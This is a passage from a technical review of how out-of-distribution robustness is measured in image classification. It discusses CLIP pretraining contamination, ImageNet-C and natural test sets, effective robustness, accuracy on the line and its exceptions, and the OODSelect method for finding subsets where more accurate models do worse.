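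The table shows the average accuracy of each method, all starting from the same CLIP model. CLIPood is a fine-tuning method that keeps the model close to the original CLIP. The last row is for a model also trained on images from the test domain.

| Model | In-pretraining | Out-of-pretraining | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 79.0% | 48.1% | 71.5% |
| ERM | 71.1% | 47.0% | 65.5% |
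| MIRO | 81.7% | 52.4% | 75.0% |
| MIRO with weight averaging | 84.1% | 57.2% | 77.7% |
| CLIPood | 84.7% | 57.1% | 78.1% |
| Trained on the test domain too | 91.0% | 75.8% | 86.8% |

Every method did much worse on the out-of-pretraining images. Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mostly rely on pretrained features and learn few new ones that generalise. The best methods still beat ERM by about 10 points on these images, which is some progress.

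The name "out-of-pretraining" is misleading, because a low score does not show that an image or its style was absent from pretraining. The score depends on the correct label, so an image can also score low because it is difficult for CLIP for another reason, such as a small object. Even the model trained on the test domain lost 15 points on low-scoring images.

A fairer measure is how far a method falls short of that model. CLIPood falls short by 6.3 points on in-pretraining images and 18.7 on out-of-pretraining images. Most of both shortfalls comes from the wildlife photos in TerraIncognita. On the other four datasets, the shortfall averages 0.4 points on in-pretraining images and 7.6 on out-of-pretraining images. These results still support the alignment hypothesis, but the problem is much more serious for some datasets than for others.

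### Distance from the fine-tuning data

In *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and tested it on 33 other datasets, after scoring how far each one is from ImageNet. The score averages how unusual the images are according to a model calibrated on ImageNet and how strongly CLIP matches them to the new dataset's class names rather than ImageNet's when given both.

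The further a dataset was from ImageNet, the less fine-tuning helped, with a correlation of −0.76. The image part of the distance score had a correlation of only −0.10 on its own, so new classes mattered much more than new-looking images. On the most distant datasets, every method that fine-tuned the whole network did worse than zero-shot CLIP. The score measures distance from the fine-tuning data, not from CLIP's pretraining data, so CLIP may still have seen a distant dataset.

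Son and colleagues also tried to make CLIP forget DomainNet, to imitate a domain it had never seen. They trained its image encoder until a classifier could no longer easily tell DomainNet images from random noise, while continuing ordinary training on other captioned images. Accuracy on DomainNet's sketches fell from 57.9% to 45.5%, so the forgetting was far from complete. Average accuracy on the 33 datasets also fell, from 51.1% to 45.5%, so the procedure removed more than CLIP's knowledge of DomainNet. The procedure is a useful stress test, but it cannot show how a model with no exposure to the domain would have performed.

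### Is broad coverage a legitimate solution?

Someone who needs a model to recognise sketches has little reason to mind that it was pretrained on them. Yu accepts this, and recommends the strongest available pretrained weights when the aim is only high accuracy. The LAION experiments support this. Replacing 13 million natural images with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on natural images by less than one point. No training method in DomainBed improves accuracy by nearly as much.

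This is a good answer to the practical problem if the developer can obtain data like those the model will encounter, but often that is impossible. A medical scanner that hasn't been built yet has produced no images, and many hospital images never appear on the public web. Even simple images can be missing from a huge collection. CLIP's original pretraining data contained almost nothing like MNIST's handwritten digits, and CLIP's best zero-shot accuracy on them was 88%, lower than that of a simple classifier using raw pixels.

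If pretraining covered the test domain, a high score is good evidence of how well the model performs on that domain, but weak evidence about domains that pretraining missed. Contamination becomes a serious error when someone uses such a score to support a claim about those other domains.

### A procedure for auditors

An auditor who can inspect the pretraining data could proceed as follows:

1. **Decide what the score should show.** If the question is whether the model works on sketches, other sketches in pretraining are acceptable, but copies of the test images are not. If the question is whether it can handle an unseen style, neither is acceptable.
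2. **List all the data behind the model.** This includes the pretraining data, the fine-tuning data and any data used to choose settings.
3. **Search for copies.** Find each test image's nearest neighbours in the pretraining data, check the closest pairs by eye, and recalculate the score without the copied images.
4. **Search for the style.** Label a random sample of pretraining images, then train a classifier to search the rest. A small sample is not enough. If none of 1,000 random images is a sketch, the true share could still be about 0.3%, or 1.2 million images in a collection of 400 million.
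5. **Measure what pretraining contributes.** Report zero-shot accuracy and linear-probing accuracy next to the fine-tuned result. If they are about as high, fine-tuning on the training domains has added little.
6. **Split the test images by alignment score.** Report both parts, and compare them with a model trained on the test domain, since low-scoring images may just be harder.
7. **Retrain without the style if the claim is important enough.** A smaller model will do if retraining the full one is too expensive. Compare it with a model trained on equally many images that include the style.

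When the pretraining data are secret, an outsider cannot carry out steps 3 and 4. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) points out that OpenAI has not released CLIP's training data, so other researchers have to rely on the company's own analysis of overlap with the test sets. The auditor should ask for such an analysis, and ask whether it covers styles as well as duplicates.

The auditor can also collect new test images after the model's pretraining has ended, or use private images that have never been online. The pretraining data then cannot contain copies of the test images, although it may still contain images in a similar style. The auditor can still do part of step 5, because measuring zero-shot accuracy requires only the model's answers. Computing the alignment score requires access to the model's internal representations, but not to its training data.

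Experiments on an open model with similar training, such as one trained on LAION, can show how much including a style in pretraining usually matters, but not whether the developer's secret dataset contains it. Unless the developer provides better evidence, the auditor should describe the domain as "held out from fine-tuning, with unknown exposure in pretraining" rather than as unseen.

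## Testing with image corruptions and with naturally different images

Researchers can test a finished model on images unlike its training data instead of holding out a domain during training. They can get such images by altering existing photos with a program or by collecting new ones. Synthetic corruptions are precise and easy to produce, while natural shifts are closer to the conditions in which models are used. If results on corrupted images predicted results on naturally different ones, researchers could use the easier test. Most of the evidence on whether they do comes from models that sort photos into ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

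### How ImageNet-C works

In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) made a test set called ImageNet-C by applying 15 types of corruption to ImageNet's validation photos:

- Noise: Gaussian noise, shot noise and impulse noise
- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- Weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- Digital changes: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

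Each type has five levels of severity, so every photo has 75 corrupted versions. Some of the programs also add random variation, such as a different pattern of fog for each photo.

Researchers are not supposed to train models on the corruptions in ImageNet-C. A network trained on one corruption usually becomes robust to that corruption but not to most others, so it would look more robust on ImageNet-C than it is.

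Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich compare each model with AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The corruption error for one type of corruption is

CE = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅),

where Eₛ is the model's error rate at severity s and Aₛ is AlexNet's. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average over the 15 types. Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100% by definition.

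Suppose a model has error rates of 40%, 50%, 60%, 70% and 80% on foggy photos, while AlexNet has 55%, 65%, 75%, 85% and 95%. The sums are 300 and 375, so the model's corruption error for fog is 300/375, or 80%. If its corruption errors for the other 14 types average 75%, its mCE is (80 + 14 × 75)/15, or about 75.3%.

A low mCE may only mean that the model is good at classifying photos in general. The relative corruption error therefore subtracts each model's error rate on unaltered photos. If that rate is 24% for the model and 44% for AlexNet, the relative error for fog is (300 − 5 × 24)/(375 − 5 × 44), or 116%. The model makes fewer mistakes than AlexNet in fog, but fog raises its error rate more.

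Hendrycks and Dietterich found the same pattern in real networks. ResNet-50 had an mCE of 76.7% but a relative mCE of 105.0%. They concluded that progress from AlexNet to ResNet had made networks more accurate but barely more robust. Some other designs improved on both measures. ResNeXt-50, which is only one percentage point more accurate than ResNet-50 on ordinary photos, had an mCE of 68.2% and a relative mCE of 88.6%.

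The main advantage of ImageNet-C is that it isolates the effect of corruption. Each corrupted photo shows the same object as the original, in the same position and against the same background, so any change in the model's answer must come from the corruption. But reusing the same photos also limits the test. If the original photos show chairs only from the front, adding noise to them won't show whether the model can recognise a chair from behind.

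### How researchers collected the natural test sets

| Test set | Collection |
|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | Researchers repeated ImageNet's original collection process to get new photos of the same classes |
| ObjectNet | Photos show objects at random rotations, from varied viewpoints and against varied backgrounds; 113 of the classes overlap with ImageNet's |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Researchers gathered hand-drawn sketches of ImageNet's classes |
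| ImageNet-R | Researchers searched mainly on Flickr for paintings, cartoons, toys, sculptures and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes |
| ImageNet-A | Researchers downloaded labelled images of 200 classes from sites such as Flickr and iNaturalist, and kept only those that a ResNet-50 misclassified |

*The Many Faces of Robustness* by Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020) introduced ImageNet-R. Most of its 30,000 images are of a kind that ImageNet left out, because ImageNet's annotators were told to collect only photos. Crowd workers chose the images that matched each search, such as "lighthouse cartoon", and graduate students then checked the labels.

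Natural test sets are less controlled than ImageNet-C because several things usually change at once. Even results on ImageNet-V2, which was meant to reproduce ImageNet, are hard to interpret. Models were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on it than on the original test set, but according to a later analysis that Hendrycks and colleagues cite, correcting for a statistical bias in how the new photos were selected reduces the drop to about 3.6 points.

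### Why ImageNet-A was easy for later models

ImageNet-A looked extremely difficult at first, but better models improved on it very quickly. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) compared results on many test sets in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet scored close to chance on ImageNet-A, where chance is 0.5% because there are 200 classes. Among models more accurate than ResNet-50, each extra percentage point on ImageNet came with at least 8 extra points on ImageNet-A.

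The selection process explains this pattern. It picks images that one network gets wrong, and other networks may classify some of them correctly. Suppose ResNet-50 misclassifies 1,000 of 10,000 downloaded images, and a better network misclassifies 700 of those 1,000 and 100 of the others. The better network's accuracy on the whole download is 92%, only two points above ResNet-50's. On a test set made from ResNet-50's 1,000 mistakes, however, the better network scores 30% and ResNet-50 scores zero.

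The same thing happened with Swag, a test of common-sense reasoning about text that was also filtered against existing models. When it came out, the best model had 59% accuracy and a human expert had 85%. Two months later, a new language model called BERT reached 86%. A low initial score on a filtered test is therefore poor evidence of a lasting weakness.

### Effective and relative robustness

More accurate models usually do better on shifted images too, a pattern called accuracy on the line. A higher score on shifted images may therefore reflect general accuracy rather than any special ability to handle the shift.

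Taori and colleagues illustrate the problem with two models. Model A's accuracy falls from 80% on the standard test to 75% on shifted images, while model B's falls from 90% to 76%. Taori and colleagues would call model A more robust because it loses only 5 points, compared with model B's 14, even though model B is slightly more accurate on the shifted images.

To separate robustness from accuracy, they first estimate what an ordinary model would score. They plot standard accuracy against shifted accuracy for models without any special robustness training and fit a straight line. Before fitting, they convert each accuracy p to ln(p/(1 − p)), which spreads out values near 0% and 100%. The line gives a predicted shifted accuracy β(x) for any standard accuracy x. The effective robustness of a model f is

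ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

where acc₁ is its accuracy on the standard test and acc₂ its accuracy on the shifted images.

Suppose ordinary models with 80% standard accuracy get 69% on the shifted images, and ordinary models with 90% standard accuracy get 80%. Model A's effective robustness is then 75 − 69 = 6 points, and model B's is 76 − 80 = −4 points.

Effective robustness alone can make a harmful method look good. Taori and colleagues therefore also define relative robustness, which is the change in shifted accuracy when a method turns a model f into a new model f′:

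τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f).

If a researcher had made model A by applying some method to model B, the method's relative robustness would be 75 − 76 = −1 point. The method would have increased effective robustness but made the model slightly worse on the shifted images it was meant to help with. A useful method needs positive values for both measures. Of the two models, model B is the better choice for use on the shifted images.

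This happens with adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist tiny changes designed to fool it. Taori and colleagues tested adversarially trained networks on ImageNet-Vid-Robust, where a model must classify a video frame and its near-identical neighbours correctly. The networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But among those based on ResNet-50, average relative robustness was −8.5 points, so ordinary training would have given higher accuracy on this test, on average.

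### The 2020 comparison of synthetic and natural shifts

Researchers had often claimed that a method improved robustness because it raised accuracy on corrupted images. Taori and colleagues checked whether such gains carried over to naturally different images. They tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, which made their study about 100 times larger than earlier ones. They list 78 standard models, 86 with a robustness method and 30 trained on much more data, although these figures add up to only 194.

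The natural tests were ImageNet-V2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-A and four tests based on video frames. The synthetic tests included 38 types of corruption, changes of artistic style and adversarial attacks.

Among the non-standard models, effective robustness to corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNet-V2. A correlation of that size accounts for about 6% of the variation. For adversarial attacks the correlation was −0.05. Results for corruptions varied widely between natural tests:

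| Natural test | Correlation with robustness to corruptions |
|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.24 |
| ObjectNet | −0.01 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.35 |
| YTBB-Robust (single video frames) | 0.52 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust (single video frames) | 0.61 |

The figure for ImageNet-V2 is the best known, but it needs some care because there was very little effective robustness for any synthetic test to predict. Standard accuracy predicted accuracy on ImageNet-V2 almost perfectly, and even the most robust of the highly accurate models was only 2.1 points above that prediction. The higher correlations for video frames show that corruption tests are sometimes informative, but the corruption results alone could not have shown which natural tests they would predict.

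Training a model to handle a synthetic change can do little to help it with natural ones. Training one model on photos with altered colour saturation reduced the accuracy it lost to saturation changes from 12 points to 1. On video, the same model's accuracy still fell by 18 points between a frame and its neighbours, compared with 19 for an ordinary model.

The main exception was training on larger and more diverse data. A network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes had an effective robustness of 2.1 points on ImageNet-V2, and some networks trained on a billion Instagram images had 1.5. These gains were small for so much data, and they were inconsistent, since a network trained on 300 million images from a Google collection had −0.2 points.

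The number of training images does not seem to determine effective robustness. Taori and colleagues trained networks on parts of ImageNet, with as little as one thirty-second of the images or one eighth of the classes. The smaller training sets lowered accuracy but left effective robustness unchanged. This fits the later finding by Fang and colleagues that CLIP's robustness came from the variety of its training images.

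Taori and colleagues did not test geography, though they mention the underrepresentation of some regions in image collections as an important shift. The correlation of 0.24 therefore does not show how models perform on photos from different countries. It also covers only models from 2020 and earlier, before CLIP.

### Where synthetic augmentation helps

Hendrycks and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion in the same year. They studied training methods that distort photos, including two that also improve results on ImageNet-C without training on its corruptions.

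AugMix combines simple operations at random, such as shifting the image, reducing the number of colour levels or inverting bright pixels. DeepAugment produces stranger distortions by running each photo through a damaged neural network:

1. Take a network that outputs an image, such as one made for compressing photos or increasing their resolution.
2. Randomly change its weights and internal signals, for example by setting some to zero or reversing their sign.
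3. Pass a training photo through the network and save the distorted result with the original label.
4. Train the classifier on both the distorted and the original photos.

The objects remain recognisable, but their textures change. The table shows error rates for ResNet-50 on ImageNet-R and on ordinary ImageNet photos of the same 200 classes.

| Training | Ordinary photos | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
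| Standard | 7.9% | 63.9% |
| AugMix | 7.1% | 58.9% |
| DeepAugment | 7.5% | 57.8% |
| AugMix and DeepAugment | 8.0% | 53.2% |
| Pretraining on about ten times as many labelled photos | 7.0% | 62.8% |

Using both methods reduced the error rate on ImageNet-R by 10.7 percentage points without improving accuracy on ordinary photos, so better general accuracy cannot explain the gain. Extra pretraining on photos barely helped. Pretraining a larger network on Instagram images reduced its ImageNet-R error from 57.5% to 24.2%, but Instagram contains many artistic renditions, so ImageNet-R may not have been a new domain for that network.

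Hendrycks and colleagues also collected 1,000 blurry photos from Flickr. Every type of method that helped with ImageNet-C helped with these photos too. They took this as evidence against a sharp division between synthetic and natural robustness.

The disagreement with Taori and colleagues is smaller than it looks, because they added the DeepAugment models to their own comparison and confirmed the benefit. ResNet-50 trained with both methods had an effective robustness of 14.2 points on ImageNet-C and 10.2 points on ImageNet-R. DeepAugment provided no effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 or ObjectNet.

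A plausible explanation is that distorting textures makes a network rely more on shape, which helps when a cartoon has the right shape and the wrong texture but not when the viewpoint is unfamiliar. On DeepFashion Remixed, a clothing test that changes the size, viewpoint, zoom and visibility of garments, the standard network's score fell from 77.6 to 55.1 out of 100, and none of the methods raised the lower score above 58.3. Augmentation also helped little when the test images came from a different country. Training on artificially altered images therefore seems to help with a natural shift when the alterations and the shift change similar properties of the image.

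### Choosing more informative corruptions

Averaging over many corruptions can hide the ones most relevant to a natural shift. In Taori and colleagues' data, robustness to ImageNet-C's version of brightness changes had a correlation of 0.56 with effective robustness on ImageNet-V2, compared with about 0.25 for the average over all corruptions. The 0.56 correlation partly reflects luck, because the highest of several dozen correlations would usually be lower in a new sample. Networks trained on brightness changes also had no substantial effective robustness on the natural dataset shifts.

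Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, tried to choose corruptions more systematically. They began with 40 candidates and measured how much training on one corruption made a network robust to another. They grouped corruptions with similar results into six categories, such as blurs, colour distortions and spatial changes. They chose three corruptions at random from each category, because a test with many kinds of noise and only one colour change would mostly measure robustness to noise.

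They compared the resulting tests with five natural test sets, using 21 models. The average correlation was 0.75 for the balanced tests, and at most 0.70 for ImageNet-C and the related ImageNet-P, which measures whether answers stay the same under slight changes. The balanced tests' advantage was largest on ImageNet-R. On ImageNet-V2, the two older tests had higher correlations, at least 0.86 compared with 0.79 for the balanced tests.

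These correlations are not comparable with Taori and colleagues' 0.24, because Laugros and colleagues measured the drop in accuracy without subtracting what standard accuracy would predict. Their results support using a balanced set of corruptions, but not as a replacement for natural images.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Several recent studies examine parts of the question, although none of them repeats the 2020 comparison on the same scale with current models.

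The closest is a study of semantic segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel of an image. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested models trained on street scenes. They compared performance under 15 synthetic corruptions with performance on real photos taken at night or in rain, snow or fog. The overall correlation was 0.76, but it varied with the condition:

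| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Synthetic frost predicted performance in real fog better than synthetic fog did, so a corruption's name is a poor guide to what it tests. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy for real ones overall. This conclusion is too strong because they did not control for accuracy on clear images, and better models may have done better on all the images.

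Pretraining contamination also affects ImageNet-C. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out that web collections already contain many noisy, blurred and compressed pictures. They therefore made a replacement with six much stranger distortions, such as rebuilding a photo as a mosaic of other pictures or covering it with stickers.

The new distortions are difficult but not impossible for models to handle. A large CLIP-based model had 24.6% accuracy on the photos with stickers, and 67.4% after training on the distortions. The test separates current models much better than ImageNet-C does. However, few cameras will produce such images, and the study does not show that doing well on them predicts performance under natural shifts.

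In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six large models from OpenAI and Meta on nine kinds of common edit, including JPEG compression and changes in brightness. The models' internal representations were generally not robust to these edits, which also lowered accuracy on tasks that used the representations.

*What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) adds a little more evidence that the two kinds of test can give different results. It compared image models trained in three ways, and they ranked differently on ImageNet-C than on natural shifts. The ImageNet-C results for two of the three approaches came from only one training run each, so the difference could be due to chance.

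Other work suggests that robustness to corruptions and to natural shifts may have something in common. Mahbub and Biswas (2026), in *STAMP*, scored 27 ImageNet models by how similar each model's outputs were for photos of the same class, relative to photos of different classes. The score used only ordinary ImageNet photos. After controlling for ImageNet accuracy, it had a rank correlation of 0.66 with accuracy on ImageNet-C and 0.70 with accuracy on ImageNet-R. This is indirect evidence, because the study did not compare the two kinds of robustness directly.

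Corruptions can also help decide which images to test, even when they rank models poorly. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, used 1,000 ImageNet photos that had been rephotographed from a screen or a print. For each photo that a model originally classified correctly, they averaged the probability the model gave to the right class under 18 synthetic conditions. They then checked the photos with the lowest averages first.

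Across 44 models, checking the first 20% of the photos in this order found 67% of the failures under mild screen conditions and 45% under mild print conditions. Choosing photos by the model's confidence on the originals found 58% and 36%, and choosing at random would find about 20%. Photographing a picture again leaves its objects and scenes unchanged, so these results may not extend to new kinds of object. But a developer who can run only a few physical tests could use synthetic corruptions to choose them.

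## When in-distribution accuracy predicts performance elsewhere

A model's accuracy on ImageNet predicts its accuracy on ImageNet-V2 almost perfectly. If every new domain behaved this way, developers could choose the model with the highest in-distribution accuracy. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found the same pattern in many other shifts, but later studies found cases where it fails or reverses.

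### How accuracy on the line works

Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest neighbours and random forests to vision transformers. For each pair of distributions, they trained models on one, tested them on unseen data from both, and plotted one accuracy against the other.

The points usually lie close to a straight line if both axes use the probit transform. The transform replaces an accuracy p with Φ⁻¹(p), the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, and 84% becomes about 1. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in transformed out-of-distribution accuracy that the line accounts for.

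| Training data | Test data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photos in ten classes) | CIFAR-10.2, a close reproduction | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same ten classes in ImageNet photos | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 photos with synthetic fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 (accuracy in the worst region) | 162 | 0.984 |
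| Wildlife photos | Photos from new cameras, pretrained models | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photos | Photos from new cameras, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

On CIFAR-10.2, changing the hyperparameters, training length or amount of training data moved models along the line relating in-distribution to out-of-distribution accuracy, but not off it. Models usually lost accuracy on the new data, but by a predictable amount. Bounds like that of Ben-David and colleagues do not explain this, because they predict out-of-distribution accuracy precisely only when it equals in-distribution accuracy.

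Miller and colleagues show how a line can arise in a simple case with two classes, each a Gaussian cloud of points in d dimensions. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α and their spread by γ, and also moves their centres in a random direction. For any linear classifier that does not depend on that direction,

Φ⁻¹(out-of-distribution accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(in-distribution accuracy).

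The random movement hardly matters because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is almost perpendicular to the one the classifier uses. The remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions. If α/γ is 0.7, models with in-distribution accuracies of 90% and 95% have out-of-distribution accuracies of about 81.5% and 87.5%.

This argument fails if the shift affects a feature that some models rely on more than others do. It can also fail if the pretraining data contain information about the shift.

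### Where the line breaks down

The clearest exception was Camelyon17, the tumour-detection dataset whose test data come from a hospital not used in training. Models with 95% in-distribution accuracy ranged from about 50% to 95% accuracy at the new hospital, and averaging over ten training runs did not remove this variation.

Gaussian noise was another exception. When Miller and colleagues added independent noise to every pixel of the CIFAR-10 photos, R² was only 0.44. It rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same covariance as the photos, as their theory predicts.

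Networks pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned stayed on the usual line relating in-distribution accuracy to accuracy elsewhere for CIFAR-10.2 and the satellite images, but followed a different line for wildlife photos. Miller and colleagues suggest that pretraining helped the networks handle camera angles missing from the wildlife training set, an advantage that wouldn't apply to satellite images because they are always taken from above.

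### What the line is useful for

When models' accuracy on new domains follows a linear trend with their accuracy on the training domains, it is sensible to choose a model by its validation accuracy on the training domains. The trend line is also the baseline for measuring effective robustness, which is how far a model's accuracy on new domains is above the line.

However, the developer needs labelled data from a new domain to find where the line lies and predict a model's accuracy there. Even a line that closely fits models ranging from very poor to very good may wrongly rank the best few, whose in-distribution accuracies may differ by less than a percentage point. If pretrained models follow a different line from models trained from scratch, comparing in-distribution accuracy between the two groups can be misleading.

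### When higher in-distribution accuracy means lower accuracy elsewhere

In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022), Teney, Oh and colleagues took ten networks that the creators of the WILDS version of Camelyon17 had trained from different random starting points. They froze all but the final layer of each network and retrained that layer for one to ten passes through the data, with ten random seeds, which produced 1,000 models.

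Among models built on the same network, those with slightly higher in-distribution accuracy usually had lower accuracy at the test hospital. Most of the variation came from how long the models were trained. To cover a wider range, Teney and colleagues also trained sets of 24 final layers together, with a penalty that pushed the layers to use different features. With these included, accuracy at the test hospital rose with in-distribution accuracy up to a point, then fell.

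The choice of models can easily hide the inverse correlation. It disappeared when Teney and colleagues kept only the models trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together. Overall accuracy at the test hospital varied so much between networks that it hid the smaller trade-off within each one. The points formed a vertical line, with similar in-distribution accuracy but very different accuracy at the test hospital. Wenzel and colleagues had seen the same vertical line in an earlier large study and had reported no trade-off on any dataset.

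Comparing many architectures does not necessarily help, because different architectures often learn similar features.

On Camelyon17, ordinary training covered only a narrow range of in-distribution accuracy, so the clearest evidence of an inverse correlation comes from models that few developers would train. But Teney and colleagues also found inverse correlations, to varying degrees, on four of five other datasets using ordinary methods such as ERM and mixup. On one of these, a set of bird images with misleading backgrounds called Waterbirds, stopping training when in-distribution accuracy peaked missed the model that did best out of distribution.

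Shortcuts can make the correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy negative, and so can noisy data combined with irrelevant features, as Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line*.

### Can a benchmark with this line test for shortcuts?

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that a benchmark is misspecified for testing whether models avoid shortcuts if in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy rise together across models. A shortcut that helps in training and hurts in testing should raise in-distribution accuracy and lower out-of-distribution accuracy, so a benchmark where both rise together does not penalise shortcuts.

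According to an earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo, 2024), a good test requires the link between the shortcut and the label to reverse in the test domain or become weak enough relative to the noise.

In Colored MNIST, colour matches the label 85% of the time in training, while a model that uses shape is right 75% of the time. Testing in a new domain reveals reliance on colour only if colour matches the label less than 75% of the time there. If it matched 80% of the time, the link would be weaker than in training, but a model that used colour would still beat one that used shape.

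According to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), X-rays of collapsed lungs in one dataset often showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube could miss collapsed lungs in untreated patients. A test set of X-rays taken before treatment would expose this problem, but a random sample from another hospital might not if its X-rays of collapsed lungs also often show tubes.

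Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues found that most of the leading datasets they audited show accuracy on the line, including many from DomainBed and WILDS. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports correlations between the two rescaled accuracies of 0.95 for VLCS, 0.89 for TerraIncognita and 0.81 for PACS on the usual test domains. But Colored MNIST meets the condition by design, and Teney and colleagues' results suggest that Waterbirds does too. To find more datasets that meet it, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic.

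The argument about what a good test needs is convincing, but an observed line is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose three models have in-distribution accuracies of 80%, 85% and 90%, and all lose 20 points in a new domain because they rely equally on the background. Their accuracies lie on a perfect line even though this shortcut is very harmful. Adding a model that ignores the background and scores 82% in both domains reduces the correlation from 1 to about 0.1. The benchmark could already detect the shortcut, but the correlation didn't show this because the first three models all relied on the shortcut equally.

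Whether Camelyon17 passes the test depends on which models and which hospital the researcher picks. Miller and colleagues found no clear trend between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy on this dataset, and Teney and colleagues found an inverse one. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues trained 944 models and found a correlation of 0.80 for one unseen hospital and 0.99 for another.

The lack of a linear relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy does not prove that a benchmark tests for shortcuts, since independent pixel noise also broke this relationship on CIFAR-10. A benchmark where the relationship holds can still be useful for other purposes, such as measuring how well models cope with a new drawing style.

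### How OODSelect finds hidden failures

A strong overall correlation can also hide groups of images on which more accurate models do worse. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues developed a method called OODSelect to search for them:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the training domains and measure their in-distribution accuracy.
2. Record which out-of-distribution examples each model classifies correctly.
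3. Choose a subset size S and give every example a selection weight between 0 and 1.
4. Use gradient descent to adjust the weights so that the correlation between in-distribution accuracy and accuracy on the selected examples is as low as possible. A penalty, λ(S − Σ weights)², keeps the subset near the chosen size.
5. Measure the correlation again with models that the search did not use.

The table shows the largest subsets with a correlation of −0.3 or lower. Pearson correlation measures how well a straight line fits. Spearman correlation compares ranks, so a few extreme models affect it less. The chest X-ray models were trained on four collections to decide whether an X-ray shows any abnormality, then tested on a fifth.

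| Test data | Pearson, all examples | Largest inverse subset | Pearson, subset | Spearman, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| CivilComments (toxic online comments) | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| VLCS | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
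| TerraIncognita | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| PACS sketches | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | 0.35 |

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues say that using Spearman correlation doesn't change their conclusions. This is true for the X-rays, but the correlation becomes positive for PACS and hospital 5, so the evidence from those two is weak.

### Could the search create the effect by itself?

Researchers who search for a negative correlation will tend to find one, and even a very large subset of the data can be misleading. Suppose model A beats model B on 10,000 images. Only A is right on 500 of them, only B is right on 200, and they are both right or both wrong on the other 9,300. Removing 301 of the images that only A gets right puts B ahead on the remaining 97%.

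Reversing the order of hundreds of models at once is much harder, especially for models that the search never used. The correlation stayed strongly positive on random subsets of the X-rays. The X-ray result also held when the models used for the search and the final test came from different architecture families, although its strength changed. These checks show that the models share a pattern of errors, and that the search did not just exploit the quirks of a few.

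They do not show that shortcuts cause the pattern. Wrong labels can also produce it, because a better model is more likely to give the true answer and so be marked wrong. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues argue against this explanation because the correlation was usually near zero for the examples misclassified most often. For the X-rays, however, it fell as low as −0.44 at some subset sizes, and labelling guidelines differed between the X-ray collections. Running OODSelect on held-out in-distribution images would be a useful check, because finding equally large subsets there would rule out distribution shift as the explanation.

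The contents of the subsets help only a little. In the X-ray subset, 68% of cases had the label "Pleural Other", which covers some conditions of the lining around the lungs, compared with 61% of all test cases. For other datasets, the researchers asked AI models to describe what distinguished the selected images, but the descriptions were inconsistent and unreliable.

### Vision-language models and shortcuts

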